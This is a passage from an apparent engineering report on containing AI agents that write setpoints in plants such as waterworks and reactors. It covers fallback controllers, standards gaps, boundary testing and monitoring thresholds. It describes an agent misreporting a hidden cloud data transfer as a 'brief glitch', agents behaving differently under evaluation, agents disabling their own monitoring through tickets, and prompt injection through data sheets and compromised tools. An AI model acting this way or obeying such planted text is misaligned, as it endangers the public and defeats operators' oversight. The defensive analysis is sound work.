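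The main drawback is that the complex controller has less freedom. If engineers can certify only a small safe region, the monitor will interrupt often, even when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives the complex controller more freedom in mobile robots by using several simple controllers and recalculating the safe region for current conditions. The system stayed safe under injected faults. A plant could do something similar with separate limits for summer and winter cooling water.

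### Fallback for LLM agents

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting ideas such as Simplex to LLM agents as an open question, because these agents fail through faulty reasoning instead of broken hardware. This objection is weaker for an agent that only writes setpoints, because the monitor responds to the temperature regardless of why it is rising. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a variant, Black-Box Simplex, for controllers whose internals nobody can inspect.

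The objection is harder to answer for an agent's other outputs, such as maintenance tickets and messages to operators. Sensors don't measure whether a ticket is safe, and once an operator has believed a message, a simple controller can't take it back. Simplex can limit the later effect of these outputs on the process, but only if the technician acting on a ticket hasn't removed the sensor that the monitor relies on.

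Another approach combines a broker's simulation check with a fallback. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated reactor with three kinds of fault: a fouled cooling surface, a weakened pump and a cooling valve stuck almost shut. An LLM proposed new setpoints, a simulation tested them, and fixed rules accepted or rejected the result. After five failed retries, a conventional fallback took over.

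One small model, GPT-4.1-mini, found an acceptable solution in 28 of 30 runs, and the older GPT-4o-mini did so in 23. The researchers counted every fallback as a failure, even if it kept the reactor running, so these figures measure the models' usefulness rather than the plant's safety. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 4 of 10 runs, so the plant would have depended on the fallback in the other six.

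In a second simulation, of connected mixing tanks, neither model ever failed to switch on a pump or valve that was needed, but GPT-4o-mini sometimes switched on equipment that was not. When the main pump was weakened, 71 of GPT-4o-mini's 184 activations were unnecessary. Fallback logic should therefore put every device into a known state when it takes over, instead of correcting only the device that raised the alarm.

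A reactor run took about 50 seconds on average, fast enough for slow processes but not for ones that need a response in milliseconds. Simplex also handles unmodelled faults better than a simulation does, as long as the fault shows up in the measurements and the simple controller can still respond.

### When the agent sets off the trip too often

An agent whose goal is more product per hour will tend to run the reactor close to its limits, because output is often highest there. Suppose this causes twelve demands on the trip each year instead of one in ten years. The earlier calculation now gives 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 failures a year, or about one every eight years.

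However, that figure isn't reliable. The functional safety standards allow this method only for low demand, meaning no more than one demand a year. The reason is how hidden faults are found. Suppose technicians test the trip once a year, and its failure probability of 0.01 comes entirely from hidden faults. A fault then lasts half a year on average before a test finds it, so faults must occur at a rate of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 a year.

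With a demand every month, a demand will almost always expose a hidden fault before a test does. The trip then fails nearly as often as hidden faults occur, a little less than 0.02 times a year, or about once in 50 years. The figure of 0.12 would be right if the trip had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing on each demand, for example because the temperature sometimes rises too fast for the valve. Depending on why the trip fails, the agent has made failures about 20 to 120 times as frequent without touching the safety system.

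At this demand rate, the standards assess a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour instead. The owner would have to reassess the trip on that basis and might have to replace it.

A Simplex controller could prevent some of the demands, but it would have to prevent 119 of every 120 to bring the rate back to one in ten years. IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, lets an owner credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in demands. Even with the full credit, the calculated rate would be 1.2 demands a year, which is still too many for the low-demand method.

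It is usually better to keep the agent further from the limit. The owner can lower the agent's maximum temperature setpoint, accepting a little less product, and can withdraw its write access after a second demand in one year. This also avoids restarts, which are often riskier than steady operation.

### Running the plant by hand

Losing the agent alone shouldn't force anyone to run the waterworks by hand. Manual operation is necessary only if the supervisory system or the PLC also fails, for example after an intruder has used the agent to get further into the plant. A technician then measures the chlorine with a portable kit, reads the flow meter and adjusts the pump.

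Few industrial security practitioners are confident that their plants could run manually for long. The SANS Institute, a security training company, asked 696 of them whether their critical processes could run safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially and 40% didn't know.

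Security executives were more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. Every executive who answered expected operations to continue if the office network were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026) cautions in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS didn't publish the number of executives. Losing the office network is also less serious than losing central control. Companies that sell industrial security products sponsored the research, but their marketing interest doesn't easily explain the 40% who didn't know.

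A written fallback plan doesn't guarantee that a plant can keep running. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident, but such a plan may cover one shift and fail on the second day. In the 2026 survey, 29% tested their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% had never formally tested them. Only 58% of the executives' programmes required plant managers and frontline staff to attend incident exercises, while 83% required office IT security staff to attend.

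Manual operation can fail for lack of staff before it fails for lack of skill. Covering 48 hours takes four 12-hour shifts. The two technicians at the small waterworks could alternate at the chlorine pump, but that would leave nobody to visit the remote pumping station or rebuild the control system. The owner could arrange in advance to borrow staff from a neighbouring utility, and label the manual controls so that they can use them. Experience is also scarce, with 68% of the practitioners saying that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

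An agent can worsen this dependence over time, because staff lose manual skills they no longer use. At ENEOS Materials, an operator who joined after the AI took over the two valves may never have adjusted them on a normal shift. The waterworks could switch its agent off for one shift a month and have a technician choose the setpoints. Once or twice a year, with extra staff on site, the technician could also run the dosing pump by hand. The least experienced technician should take a regular turn, because the veteran may be away when someone has to take over.

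## Where the standards assume fixed and predictable components

A technician can run the chlorine pump by hand because the pump does the same thing at the same dial setting every time. Engineers expect this consistency from nearly everything in a control network, and much of ISA/IEC 62443 implicitly depends on it. An AI agent only partly meets that expectation, so the owner needs to know which requirements still work when a component is an agent, and what to add where they don't.

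### Deterministic but unpredictable

A component is deterministic if the same input, in the same state, always produces the same output. It is predictable if people can work out what it will do with an input nobody has tried. A PLC rule that speeds up the pump when chlorine falls below 0.8 milligrams per litre is both, because an engineer can read the rule and know what it will do at any chlorine level.

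A frozen model, whose internal values no longer change after training, can be deterministic and still hard to predict. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes such models as often deterministic, with outputs that nevertheless seem random. This is because they may receive so many different inputs. A model that reads ten sensors, each with 100 distinguishable values, has 10²⁰ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. Engineers can test only a sample and hope that similar inputs give similar outputs, but tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can change a model's output completely.

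Conversely, a program that waits a random one to five seconds before retrying a connection is not deterministic, but an engineer knows the limits of what it will do. For containment, those limits matter more than whether a component behaves the same way each time.

| | Frozen predictive model | LLM agent with memory and tools | Model that learns in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output for the same input? | Usually | Often not, since developers build in randomness and the memory changes | Only until it next learns |
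| Possible outputs | A fixed set, such as a forecast or a valve position | Any text, and any sequence of calls to its tools | Usually a fixed set |
| What changes over time | The plant around it | Its memory, and often its instructions, tools and model | The model itself |
| Main uncertainty | Unusual inputs | Which actions it will combine | Whether earlier tests still apply |

Even a frozen model can drift in two ways. Data drift occurs when the inputs change, for example because a technician fits a new sensor with a different bias voltage. Concept drift occurs when the same inputs come to mean something else. If a factory speeds up a machine, a distance that used to be safe for the operator may become unsafe, although the distance sensor and the model work as before. A model that learns in service can adapt to such changes, but its behaviour then departs from what engineers tested.

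### "The product keeps the behaviour it was certified with"

Under part 4-2 of ISA/IEC 62443, a supplier can have a component certified to a capability level. Requirement SR 3.4 of part 3-3, on software and information integrity, helps the owner detect unauthorised changes. Together they support the inference that a component whose files are unchanged still behaves as it did during assessment, which is reasonable for PLC firmware.

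An agent's behaviour depends on its saved notes and the descriptions of its tools, as well as its program files. If the agent saves a note on Tuesday that the outlet sensor reads high, it may propose a lower dose on Wednesday. The integrity check will not flag the note, because the agent had permission to write it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a supplier could change what an agent does by rewording a tool's description.

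The owner can treat all of this as configuration by fixing the versions of the model, instructions, tools and tool descriptions, checking them for changes, and starting each task with a memory that staff have reviewed. The owner also has to decide which changes need fresh approval. A certificate for the agent's software is still useful evidence about its logins, encryption and logging, but not about the setpoints the agent will choose.

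A frozen predictive model fits the standards' assumption of fixed and predictable components far better, as long as someone checks its accuracy after changes to the plant. A model that keeps learning in service contradicts that assumption, and the simplest remedy is to let a copy learn outside the plant and install the result as a new version.

### "Engineers can list the data flows in advance"

Part 3-2 requires the owner to record the data flows through each access point of a zone or conduit (ZCR 6.4). Under SR 5.2, firewalls at the boundary can then block any flow that isn't recorded.

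Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, found a flow that such a list would have missed. They ran several agents on a home-automation network, one of them on a phone with a local model. When they sent that agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its model could take in, its software switched to a cloud model and sent the data there. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", its messages to the other agents looked normal, and the user received no notice. The researchers detected the transfer by capturing network traffic, which included ten lookups of the cloud provider's address. Normal operation produced none.

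This was one forced test in a home, so it can't show how often plant agents would do the same. But nobody had tampered with the software. It was using an ordinary fallback feature that an attacker could have triggered just by overloading the agent.

A plant with a working deny-by-default rule would have blocked the transfer, so this assumption is the easiest to fix. The engineer blocks all unlisted destinations, turns off automatic fallback to other models, and decides what the agent should do when its model fails. A setpoint agent should usually stop and raise an alarm. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends an approved list of tools and versions, since some agents load new software packages as they work.

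Even a complete list of flows can't describe the meaning of free text, such as a maintenance ticket that asks for the backup chlorine sensor to be removed.

### "Every user acts for itself"

A control system identifies human users under SR 1.1 and software processes and devices under SR 1.2. It then checks, under SR 2.1, whether the identified user has permission for the action. This works as long as whoever sends the command is also the one who wants it carried out.

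A confused deputy breaks the link between the two. Norm Hardy, who named the problem in 1988, described a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory, which also held the billing records. A user with no access to those records named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. Nobody had stolen a password, and the compiler had used only permissions it was supposed to have.

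In the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing example, a company gives an AI agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then sends the agent carefully worded requests through that tool. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly. Every action appears in the logs as the work of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

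The same thing can happen at the waterworks if a supplier's data sheet contains a hidden instruction to change the chlorine dose. The agent sends the request with its genuine certificate, which the broker recognises. SR 2.12, on non-repudiation, lets staff prove that the agent sent the request, but not where the instruction originated.

If a person made the request, the owner can fix this by limiting the agent to actions that both it and the person are allowed to take. A technician who may view the chlorine setpoint but not change it shouldn't be able to change it through an agent that can. The agent's software has to pass on the technician's identity, and the broker has to check it for every request. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

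A data sheet has no account whose permissions the broker could check. The owner can instead withdraw the setpoint tool from any session in which the agent has read outside text, or use two agents, one that reads documents and one that writes setpoints, with only numbers in fixed fields passing between them. Both solutions make the agent less useful, because an agent that has just read the pump manual to diagnose a fault couldn't restart the pump itself. This loss of usefulness is reasonable for equipment that can hurt someone. A malicious document can still cause the first agent to pass on a wrong number, so the broker's limits have to remain in place.

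CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends recording an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. This helps investigators distinguish the agent's actions from others, but they still need the agent's inputs to find out who influenced it.

### "A passed test will pass again"

SR 3.3 requires a control system to support checks of its security functions during acceptance tests and scheduled maintenance. If a firewall blocks a forbidden connection in March and nobody changes it, it will very probably block the same connection in June.

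An agent may respond to the same prompt with different actions. The Australian Signals Directorate attributes this to randomness in the model, differences in the text it is given, and changes in its environment. It also warns that some agents behave differently while being evaluated. Even without that problem, an agent that makes a bad request in 5% of cases of a certain kind has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing all of 20 independent tests of that kind.

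With its randomness turned off, the agent may give the same answer to an identical input, but its answers can still be hard to predict because tomorrow's chlorine readings and notes will differ from today's.

Frozen predictive models have a related problem. Programmers usually test ordinary software against a written specification and can trace each requirement to a piece of code. TR 5469 explains that in machine learning, the training data largely replace the specification. If developers add data to correct one dangerous behaviour, they may change another that had already passed its tests, so they have to repeat all the tests, not just the one that failed.

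The best fix is to enforce any requirement that must always hold in a component that responds the same way to the same input. A broker that rejects a setpoint of 8 today will reject it tomorrow, whatever the agent's reason for sending it. Tests of the agent are still useful, but the owner should treat the results as estimates of a failure rate rather than as a pass or fail.

### "Normal traffic is regular"

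A supervisory system that polls its PLCs once a minute produces very regular traffic, which makes unfamiliar traffic easy to notice. SR 6.2 requires continuous monitoring, and many monitoring products learn a baseline of normal traffic and flag departures from it. IEC describes a stricter use of baselines, in which an industrial device can access other devices only after being checked against its own baseline behaviour.

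An LLM agent may read three values while investigating one alarm and 300 while investigating the next. If the monitor's baseline is wide enough to include both, an intruder using the agent's credentials can read a great deal without standing out, but a narrow baseline will cause many false alarms. CISA advises owners to compare how often false alarms occur with how often real problems do. Suppose a monitor checks 100 agent actions a day and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which makes about 365 false alarms a year. If the agent takes one harmful action a year and the monitor catches 90% of such actions, only about one alarm in 400 is real, and operators will soon stop checking the alarms.

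Commands leaving the conduit are easier to monitor than the agent's reads, because the broker forwards only a few and they follow a regular pattern however much the reads vary. A frozen model that takes the same 40 readings every minute doesn't need this workaround, because its traffic is as regular as a PLC's.

### "A failed component is easy to recognise"

SR 3.6, "Deterministic output", lets the engineer choose a fallback, such as the fixed chlorine setpoint of 1.2, but something has to trigger it. This is easy when a PLC crashes, because a watchdog timer detects that the program has stopped responding.

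An agent that has confused two units keeps sending well-formed requests at the usual times, perhaps with a convincing explanation. TR 5469 describes a similar problem in classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories), which often fail silently by giving wrong answers with high confidence. SR 3.6 leaves a further gap because it covers only attacks that prevent normal operation. A product could meet the requirement and have no response at all to an agent's own error or misalignment, so the owner's specification should name those causes too.

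Since the agent can't be relied on to report its own failure, the repair is a supervisor that doesn't depend on it. ISO and IEC describe three ways for such a supervisor to detect trouble:

- It can look for inputs unlike the training data. Separate limits on each input will miss some of these, because a model may have seen hot days and high flows but never a hot day with a high flow.
- It can compare outputs with fixed limits, as the broker does.
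- It can use limits that move with the state of the process, as a Simplex monitor does.

If the limits are too tight, the AI does little more than imitate the limiter, and the owner might as well remove the AI. For setpoints and valve positions, a well-adjusted supervisor makes the assumption of predictable behavior hold fairly well, whatever kind of AI is in charge. An agent's advice and tickets have no equivalent safe fixed output, so the only fallback is to stop delivering them.

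### AI in functional safety standards

Functional safety engineers have been more cautious than network engineers. Their basic standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 builds on it for process plants. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508's software part mentions only one use of AI, fault correction, and marks it "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. It has no method for assuring a learned model. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the first edition of TR 5469, confirms that established functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it.

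TR 5469, a technical report that contains no requirements, helps describe the gap by sorting AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose values an engineer chose. Class II needs additional methods that already exist. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. Deep neural networks usually belong to class II or III. A general-purpose LLM agent is hard to place anywhere but class III because its task, inputs and outputs are all open-ended.

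The report combines the class with a usage level, which describes how the AI affects a safety function. The plant examples below are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A neural network that trips a reactor |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that diagnoses worn safety sensors |
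| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system; B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically | An agent that drafts the trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An agent whose setpoints change how often the trip has to act |
| D | No effect on the safety function, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | An adviser with no path to the plant |

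ISO and IEC knew of no adequate set of methods for class III technology at any level from A1 to C. That leaves level D, where the existing risk reduction concepts apply to every class. An LLM agent that optimises a reactor belongs to level C even if it can't reach the safety system, because it can raise the demand rate on the trip. To move the agent to level D, the owner has to restrict its setpoints so that it can't affect how often or how severely the trip has to act, which may remove most of the agent's benefit.

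The scheme likewise allows learning in service only at level D. Above that level, a model may learn only during development. However, developers can use additional tests and supervision to justify a role at level C or higher for a frozen class II model.

At level C, this is stricter than the treatment of human operators, who also raise the demand rate and whose reasoning no standard can verify. Plants have decades of experience of how often operators cause trips, and hazard analyses already allow for it. An owner with several years of such data for one frozen controller could argue for similar treatment, but the owner of an LLM agent whose supplier replaces the model twice a year would have to start collecting data again after each replacement.

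ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, the general functional safety standards don't comprehensively cover safety-critical AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists part 1, on requirements, as a project that the German body began in February 2025. Part 3, on examples, reached the committee draft stage, with voting and comments closing on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI says the series also includes general advice on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. An owner who follows a draft should expect its details to change.

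### Rules for grids and other utilities

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses some of the same problems. It classes AI as high-risk if the provider intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must then manage risks, keep logs, and allow for human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a model may keep learning in service without one if the provider planned and documented the changes from the start. This is more permissive than TR 5469. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties.

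It isn't obvious which plant agents the Act covers. An agent that adjusts chlorine to save money has an economic purpose, but its failure could endanger health. A cautious provider would treat the agent as a safety component.

In North America, the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards require electric utilities to justify the connections into their most important control systems and to authorise changes to the software there. The standards apply to agents as they do to other software, so an agent on a covered system can't update itself without authorisation. But the rule about software changes won't stop an agent from changing a generator's output through an approved connection, because doing so doesn't change any software.

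### Are the existing standards enough?

Some industrial security specialists think AI requires little change to security practice. In *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Labs quotes Lee Coffey of the automation company Rockwell, who says AI "doesn't fundamentally change how cybersecurity should be managed". Similarly, Scott Reynolds, the former ISA president who sees little risk from embedded AI, says the public AI tools that employees use without permission need an internet connection, which a control network shouldn't have. Control's *IEC 62443 and zero trust* (2025) argues that the seven foundational requirements shouldn't change, even though the document that applies them dates from 2013.

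Zhan and colleagues partly disagree. They believe that authenticated messages and other established techniques transfer directly to networks of agents. They think the trust model does not, because it assumes programmed components with fixed capabilities. They did not measure this, but an incident on their network illustrates it. After a series of forged test messages, the coordinating agent began treating the whole channel as untrustworthy and rejected genuine commands from its operator until a person confirmed them by another route. A conventional intrusion prevention system can also block a legitimate channel after an attack, but its owner can read the blocking rule beforehand, whereas nobody had written such a rule for the agent.

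TR 5469 separates two kinds of malicious input. Some inputs break the software, for example by overflowing its memory, and for these it refers readers to ISA/IEC 62443 and other existing standards. Others make the model compute the wrong answer while the software works correctly, and for these it concludes that existing standards for non-AI systems aren't sufficient. Prompt injection is an input of the second kind.

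Official bodies acknowledge gaps in the standards but still recommend using existing guidance. CISA notes a lack of AI standards written for OT, since the international ones mostly concern office IT, and it points owners to general AI security documents from the European standards body ETSI. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the standards for agents immature, yet recommends managing agents within existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline. These positions are consistent, because a plant that waits for a dedicated standard will lack even the existing controls in the meantime.

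The IEC committee and ISA99 are revising parts of the 62443 series to recognise emerging technologies. Their example is the industrial internet of things, not AI, but some of the work is relevant to agents. In the specification they published in December 2025, they point out that the traditional trust model assumes all users and devices inside a perimeter behave responsibly. An agent is more likely to break that assumption than any other. IEC will withdraw the specification automatically after four years.

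How far each side is right depends on the AI. Reynolds's confidence is justified for a frozen model that monitors a pump from inside the pump's zone, if the plant checks the accuracy of the model's forecasts. It is almost as justified for a frozen controller that operates a few valves, if the owner adds independent limits and a safety system that the controller can't weaken.

Zhan and colleagues have the better argument about LLM agents with write access. Zones, certificates and deny-by-default rules still keep such an agent away from everything it doesn't need, but the owner can't use them to determine whose wishes it is carrying out or whether a permitted command is wise. The existing standards only partly cover an LLM adviser with no path to the plant, because they can protect the controllers from it but not the operators who believe it. These documents offer the least support for a model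 that learns in service, even if it controls only one valve, because each round of learning can invalidate the evidence on which its owner approved it.

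## Testing, monitoring and isolating an installed agent

Each new version of an agent's model can make earlier evidence about the agent out of date, so the owner should mainly test the boundary around it, which consists of the broker, the firewalls and the PLC's own limits. If these controls work for every request the agent could make, the owner knows the most harm it can do through them, even without predicting its requests.

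### Replacing the agent with a test program

Process plants already test new control equipment in stages. IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024) covers factory acceptance tests, site acceptance tests and site integration tests. *FAT and SAT tests on industrial devices*, from Spain's national cyber security institute (INCIBE), lists the configuration, the safety devices and the operators' training among the usual site checks. These checks mostly confirm that equipment does what the owner ordered, but a containment test also has to confirm that the equipment rejects everything else.

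The engineer first tests the agent on a copy of the installation. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend testing AI on dedicated test infrastructure first, then on more realistic non-production systems with real hardware. For the waterworks, the copy could consist of a second broker with the same rules, a spare PLC of the same model and a simulated tank. It should have its own passwords and keys, so that someone who breaks into the copy can't use its credentials to get into the plant.

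The engineer then replaces the agent with a simple test program that has the same network position, permissions and tools but no AI model. The program sends each request on a list and records how the broker, the PLC and the simulated process respond.

The list of permitted requests can be complete if the agent has few choices. Suppose the agent can choose from eight chlorine setpoints (0.8 to 1.5 milligrams per litre) and the five flows in the earlier table. That makes 40 combinations, of which the joint limit on chlorine and flow allows 32. From each of these, the program can request seven other setpoints or four other flows:

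32 × (7 + 4) = 352 requests

The broker should accept 160 of the 352 requests and refuse the other 192. With a 15-minute wait before each request, the test takes 88 hours.

The engineer can test each rule on both sides of its limit, then send many random messages to look for crashes. Listing every forbidden request is impossible because there is always another way to malform a message.

| Rule | What the test program does | Required result |
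|---|---|---|
| Identity | Sends a valid request with an expired certificate | Refusal and an alert |
| Path | Tries to connect to every address and port not on the approved list | No connection |
| Command type | Tries to change the pH setpoint | Refusal |
| Range | Goes one step beyond the usual range, then one step beyond the outer limits | A wait for two approvals, then refusal |
| Rate | Requests a second change after 14 minutes | Refusal |
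| Expiry | Repeats an old request | Refusal |
| Dual approval | Sends a request that one person approves twice | No change until a second person approves |
| Overload | Sends thousands of requests a minute | Other programs keep working |
| Device failure | Sends a permitted request while the boundary device has no power | Nothing passes, and the PLC uses its fallback setpoint |

The engineer should also send a setpoint of 8 from the broker's own computer. The supervisory system or the PLC has to refuse it, because an intruder who took over the broker could send the same setpoint.

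The broker must refuse the right requests, and the process must also stay within the worst case that the engineer calculated. Suppose the program lowers the flow from 20 to 10 cubic metres per minute and immediately sends a request to lower the chlorine from 1.2 to 1.1. If the broker checks the new flow setting instead of the measured flow, it will accept the request while the pump is still slowing down. The product of concentration and contact time could then briefly fall to 1.1 × 15 = 16.5, which is above the requirement of 15 but below the design minimum of 18. The water would still be safe, but the test would have shown that the calculation was wrong, and the engineer would have to correct the rule before the agent goes into service.

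Some of the tests need to be repeated at the plant because its wiring or firmware may differ from the copy's. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance* (2026), a guide for owners preparing for an assessment, says that scans and tests that may affect a running system need a risk justification and the owner's approval. At the waterworks, a technician can run the chlorine pump by hand during the test so that an accepted command doesn't affect the water.

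The test program can't show whether an operator would believe a persuasive but false message. The owner has to test the people who receive messages and maintenance tickets, for example by sending them occasional fake requests, as suggested earlier for approvers.

### From test results to an achieved level

The achieved security level describes an installed, operating zone or conduit, so results from the copy can support a claimed level but can't establish it, though a single failure can refute it. The chlorine conduit has a target of (3, 4, 3, 1, 3, 3, 3), with level 4 for use control because the owner wants dual approval. If one person can approve the same request twice, the conduit doesn't achieve that level. If the boundary device passes traffic when it loses power, the conduit doesn't achieve level 3 for restricted data flow.

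Passing every test supports the claim only for the requirements the engineer tested. The level also does not show whether 1.5 milligrams per litre is a sensible upper limit. The test report should therefore state both the achieved vector and the worst effect on the process that any accepted sequence of requests produced.

Since 17 February 2026, owners have been able to get a whole installation assessed under ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification*. The scheme offers inspection, which gives the owner a report on the installation at one point in time, and certification, which lasts three years with a surveillance review in each of the first two. Assessors use documents, observation and tests, and they grant a certificate only if they find no unmet requirements among those that apply. A documented compensating measure can substitute for a missing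 technical feature.

The scheme's assessors may examine only a sample of zones, so the owner should ask them to include the agent's zone. According to the ISA Security Compliance Institute, the scheme also excludes cases in which cloud functions can "directly or indirectly make changes to the equipment under control". Read literally, this rules out a setpoint agent whose model runs in a vendor's cloud, even if a broker at the plant checks every request. The owner could run the model on site, or do without the certificate and have an independent assessor run the same boundary tests.

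### Why good runs by the agent prove little

Suppose the agent makes five requests a day for a year, and all 1,825 are sensible. If it never requested a setpoint of 8, the year's record is no evidence that the broker would refuse one, because a broker with no rules would have produced the same record.

A good record is also weak evidence about the agent. After n independent requests without a harmful one, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful requests is about 3/n. For one year's 1,825 requests, that is 0.16%, or about three harmful requests a year. To show with the same confidence that the agent makes at most one harmful request in ten years, the owner would need about 55,000 requests without a harmful one, or 30 years of operation. This also assumes that the agent and the conditions stay the same throughout.

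Trials of the agent are still useful for deciding whether it saves enough chlorine to justify using it, and they can also expose gaps in the boundary. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly assessing whether an agent can bypass safeguards such as input filters and communication barriers. In the copy, the engineer can tell the real agent to reach the PLC by any means. If it succeeds, it has found a path that the test program missed, but a newer model might succeed even if this one fails.

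### Changes that require re-approval

The owner needs a rule for deciding which changes matter, because an agent's notes may change every hour. A North American grid standard, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, requires authorisation for changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". The owner can extend this requirement to any change in what the agent reads, what it can do, or how the plant responds.

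| Change | How staff can detect it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Checksums of a local model; for a cloud model, vendor notices and a nightly set of fixed questions | Trials of the agent and a review of its assumed skill |
| Instructions | Comparison with the approved text before each task | Trials of the agent |
| Memory | Comparison with the last version that staff reviewed | Review of any notes that later tasks will use |
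| Tools and their descriptions | An approved list with versions and checksums | The assessment of harmful combinations, then the boundary tests |
| Data sources | Firewall records of new connections, and messages that fail the format check | A review of who can write to the new source |
| Plant modifications | A question about agents on every engineering change form | The worst-case calculation and the process tests |

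The boundary tests remain valid when the agent's model changes, because the test program didn't use a model. This avoids much of the retesting when a vendor releases a new version twice a year. Adding a tool does require new tests, because the agent can then make requests that the old tests didn't include.

Software checks will miss some plant modifications. Suppose a technician replaces the worn chlorine pump with an oversized spare like the one described earlier. The agent, the broker and every checksum are unchanged, but the highest dose the pump can produce at low flow has risen from 4 to 20 milligrams per litre. The technician may never have heard of the agent, so the pump replacement form has to include a question about whether an agent can affect the pump.

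Changes in an agent's behaviour need to be monitored separately from changes in its configuration. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* distinguishes configuration baselines, which record items such as firmware versions, from the behavioural baselines used in network monitoring. Operators can detect an edited instruction file by checking it against the configuration baseline. If the vendor replaces a cloud model without notice and the agent begins to make more requests or different ones, comparing its traffic with the behavioural baseline may reveal the change.

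The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends attestation, in which the agent's software proves cryptographically that its code is unmodified, and a way to roll back to an earlier working version. An urgent security patch shouldn't have to wait for full testing. The owner can install it immediately and restrict the agent to proposing changes until the tests are finished.

### Keeping inputs and outputs together

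Investigators need the agent's inputs as well as its separate logged identity. In the December guidance, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. For each chlorine request, one record could hold:

- the request number and time
- the versions of the model, instructions and tools
- the readings, documents and notes that the agent received
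- the agent's request and stated reason
- the broker's decision and the rule it applied
- the chlorine level and flow over the next hour

If the agent lowers the dose after reading a supplier's manual, staff can find the manual. They can also compare the agent's notes with the broker's record. If the notes mention raising the chlorine but the broker recorded a reduction, either the agent made an error or someone has altered a record.

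Full records can become very large, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that much of their content may be repetitive. The waterworks could keep complete records of every request to change the plant and delete records of routine reading sessions after 90 days. Staff should review refused requests first, because they show where the agent tried to exceed its authority.

In the January 2026 principles, the UK's NCSC and its partners, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, note that plants may switch off some monitoring rules during maintenance to reduce false alarms, and that attackers could use this to hide. An agent that can write maintenance tickets might therefore be able to turn off its own monitoring. A person should confirm the work before anyone disables an alarm, and the alarm should come back on automatically when the planned period ends.

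### Thresholds for reverting to conventional control

The December guidance leaves the thresholds for returning to conventional control to each owner. For the waterworks, the table adds four to the two suggested earlier:

| Signal | Threshold | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the process data | 5 minutes | The broker refuses requests until new data arrive |
| Refused requests | 3 in an hour | The broker closes the return path |
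| Product of chlorine and contact time | Below 18 | The broker closes the return path and alerts the operator |
| Unapproved model, tool or instructions | Any | The broker closes the return path |
| Connection attempt to an unlisted address | Any | The firewall disconnects the agent's zone |
| Missing log records | 1 minute | The broker closes the return path |

Once the return path closes, the PLC switches to its fallback setpoint of 1.2. The separate protective trip still has to work, since a broken pump, rather than the agent, may cause a low chlorine reading.

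These thresholds won't catch a plausible request that is wrong for the conditions. A statistical monitor might, but harmful requests are so rare that most of its alarms will be false. In an earlier example with 100 monitored actions a day, only about one alarm in 400 was real. Monitoring only requests to change the plant raises that proportion.

Suppose the agent makes 1,825 requests a year, of which two are harmful. A monitor flags 80% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones:

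True alarms: 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 a year

False alarms: 1,823 × 0.02 = 36.5 a year

About one alarm in 24 is real. If each takes half an hour to investigate, the work adds up to 19 hours a year, which even two technicians can manage. But if every alarm also closed the return path, the agent would be cut off about 38 times a year, nearly always because of a false alarm, and staff might disable the monitor.

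The engineer can add a second check that compares the measured chlorine with a forecast. Suppose it flags 70% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. Both will then flag the same request this often:

True alarms: 2 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 1.1 a year

False alarms: 1,823 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1.8 a year

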